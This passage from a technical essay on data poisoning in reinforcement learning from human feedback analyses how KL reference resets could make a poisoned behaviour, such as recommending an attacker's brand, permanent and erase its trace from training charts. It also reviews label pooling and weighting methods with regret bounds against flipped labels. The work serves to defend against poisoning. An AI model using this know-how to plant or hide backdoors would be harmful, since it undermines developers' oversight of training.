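*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) proposes an alternative to a fixed distance limit. The reference model makes minimal corrections to the policy's outputs, so the constraint strengthens when the outputs deteriorate and relaxes when they improve. In dialogue and code generation, this gave higher rewards and stable training even when the policy had moved far from the reference. The constraint should work well against broken or repetitive text, but a fluent recommendation for an attacker's brand may need no correction, in which case the constraint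 would do little to limit it.

### Resets and the warnings they remove

In long reinforcement learning runs, developers often replace the reference with the current policy periodically. Huang, Jiang and colleagues list DeepSeek and Kimi models among those trained this way. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference as a way to control the strength of regularization, because updating the reference every round in effect optimizes the reward without a penalty.

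The number of resets matters more than the number of training steps. The reference is fixed between resets, so each stretch of training can add at most Δ/β, and k resets permit a total of (k + 1)Δ/β. In the running example, three resets would let the behavior reach 75%, the same as four rounds with a moving reference, however long the run lasted.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* describes at least three resets in a sequence of eight runs that took about 16,000 GPU hours. The team found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and slowed learning. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's record of earlier gradients. Extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop on programming problems, but training recovered after a reset. Because they changed the reference and the optimizer together, the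 recovery can't be attributed to the new reference alone.

The project used program-checked rewards, with a β of only 0.0001, but the concern is about using the same procedure with human feedback. The team reset the reference policy when validation scores dropped, progress stalled or KL divergence rose suddenly, any of which could also be a sign of poisoning. After a reset, the KL reading returns to zero and the penalty no longer pulls the policy back toward its earlier behavior. If a false reward caused the rise in KL, the reset would make the change permanent and remove the evidence of it from the training charts.

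NVIDIA's team did investigate at least one warning, a sudden increase in response length during the third run. The model was repeating its answers and failing to stop, so the team changed the reward to penalize responses that didn't end properly.

An automatic rule leaves less room for such judgment. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in the user's language instead of English, and reset the reference whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2. Resetting made sense because the behavior they wanted was far from the starting model, and the original reference slowed the switch. On one mathematics benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with their full method gave answers that were both correct and in the right language 32.3% of the time, against 23.4% for the best alternative. But if the KL loss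 is a per-token average, as is usual in GRPO, 0.2 corresponds to 200 nats over a 1,000-token response, so each reset accepts a very large change that no one has examined.

The quality of the policy that becomes the new reference also matters. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a method for stabilizing reinforcement learning with samples from an anchor model. It reports that resetting the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave better final performance than never resetting it. It also compares runs started from two checkpoints of the same model, one at its peak and one after its performance had dropped. Training improved both, but the run from the better checkpoint finished markedly higher.

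Developers can keep most of the benefits of resets and still watch for poisoning, although this doesn't restore the cap on drift from the original model. They can store the original model, measure divergence from it after every reset, and test each checkpoint for unwanted behavior before it becomes the reference. They can also keep every old reference so that they can go back to one if a later test finds a problem.

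### Reducing the error in the labels

An anchor limits the damage from a given reward error, while better handling of labels can reduce the error itself. Halving Δ halves every total tilt in the table. Developers can trim the pairs with the most potential influence, as Yang and colleagues do, pool labels from several rounds, or give less weight to comparisons the learner is uncertain about.

Pooling works better with a fixed reference than with a moving one. Suppose an attacker adds an error of range Δ in the first round and then leaves, and every round contributes the same number of labels on the same comparisons. For small shares of false labels, the error in the pooled reward falls to about Δ/2 in the second round and Δ/3 in the third. With a fixed reference, the tilt in the running example falls from 2 nats to 0.5 by the fourth round. With a moving reference, the old labels add more tilt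 every round, and the total reaches 4.2 nats by the fourth. The total would have stayed at 2 if each round's labels had been used in only one round. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting from the original model, which avoids this accumulation.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study weighting in online learning, where the learner collects one comparison per episode and updates its policy as it goes. The reference in what they call a fixed-reference protocol is a single recorded sequence of states and actions, which people compare with each new sequence. The algorithm has no penalty for moving away from this reference, so the guarantee limits lost reward and not drift from an original model.

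Their attacker sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it and can flip at most C labels in K episodes. Before a label arrives, the algorithm checks how well earlier comparisons cover the features of the new one. If coverage is poor, one label could change the estimated reward a great deal, so the algorithm gives it less weight. The attacker can't influence this weight by choosing the label. A prompt with a rare trigger is likely to have poorly covered features, so the first false labels on it would get less weight. Honest labels on a new topic would also get less weight, and the weights rise as similar comparisons accumulate.

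Ni and Lai bound the *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. For ordinary expected reward, it is at most of the order of

(d/κ)(√K + C),

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of reward features and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that relates reward gaps to preference probabilities. With 10,000 episodes and 100 flips, the two terms in the second bracket are equal, so the attack only doubles the bound.

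The main result covers a stricter goal, the average reward in the worst share α of outcomes. This goal divides the flip term by α, which makes it 20 times as large for the worst 5%. Averages over rare bad outcomes are more sensitive to poisoning because a few false labels can affect those outcomes. In simulations with four kinds of attack, weighting consistently reduced regret compared with the same robust method without weights.

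Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources of labels, such as different annotators or reward models. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over K episodes. Their weighted method has regret on the order of √(K/M) + ω, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Treating the imperfect labels as correct can lead to regret on the order of ω√K. With K = 10,000 and ω = 50, ignoring constants, label errors contribute 50 to the regret of the weighted method, but can contribute 5,000 if the labels are treated as correct. Adding sources helps only until √(K/M) falls to about ω, which takes four sources in this example. Their reference policy also serves only to produce responses for comparison.

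Both guarantees are strongest when total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If an attacker flips 5% of labels indefinitely, C and ω grow in proportion to K, and the average loss per episode doesn't shrink as training continues. Developers can make a fixed total more realistic by limiting each account's labels over its lifetime instead of per round, but an attacker who can keep opening new accounts would get around that limit.
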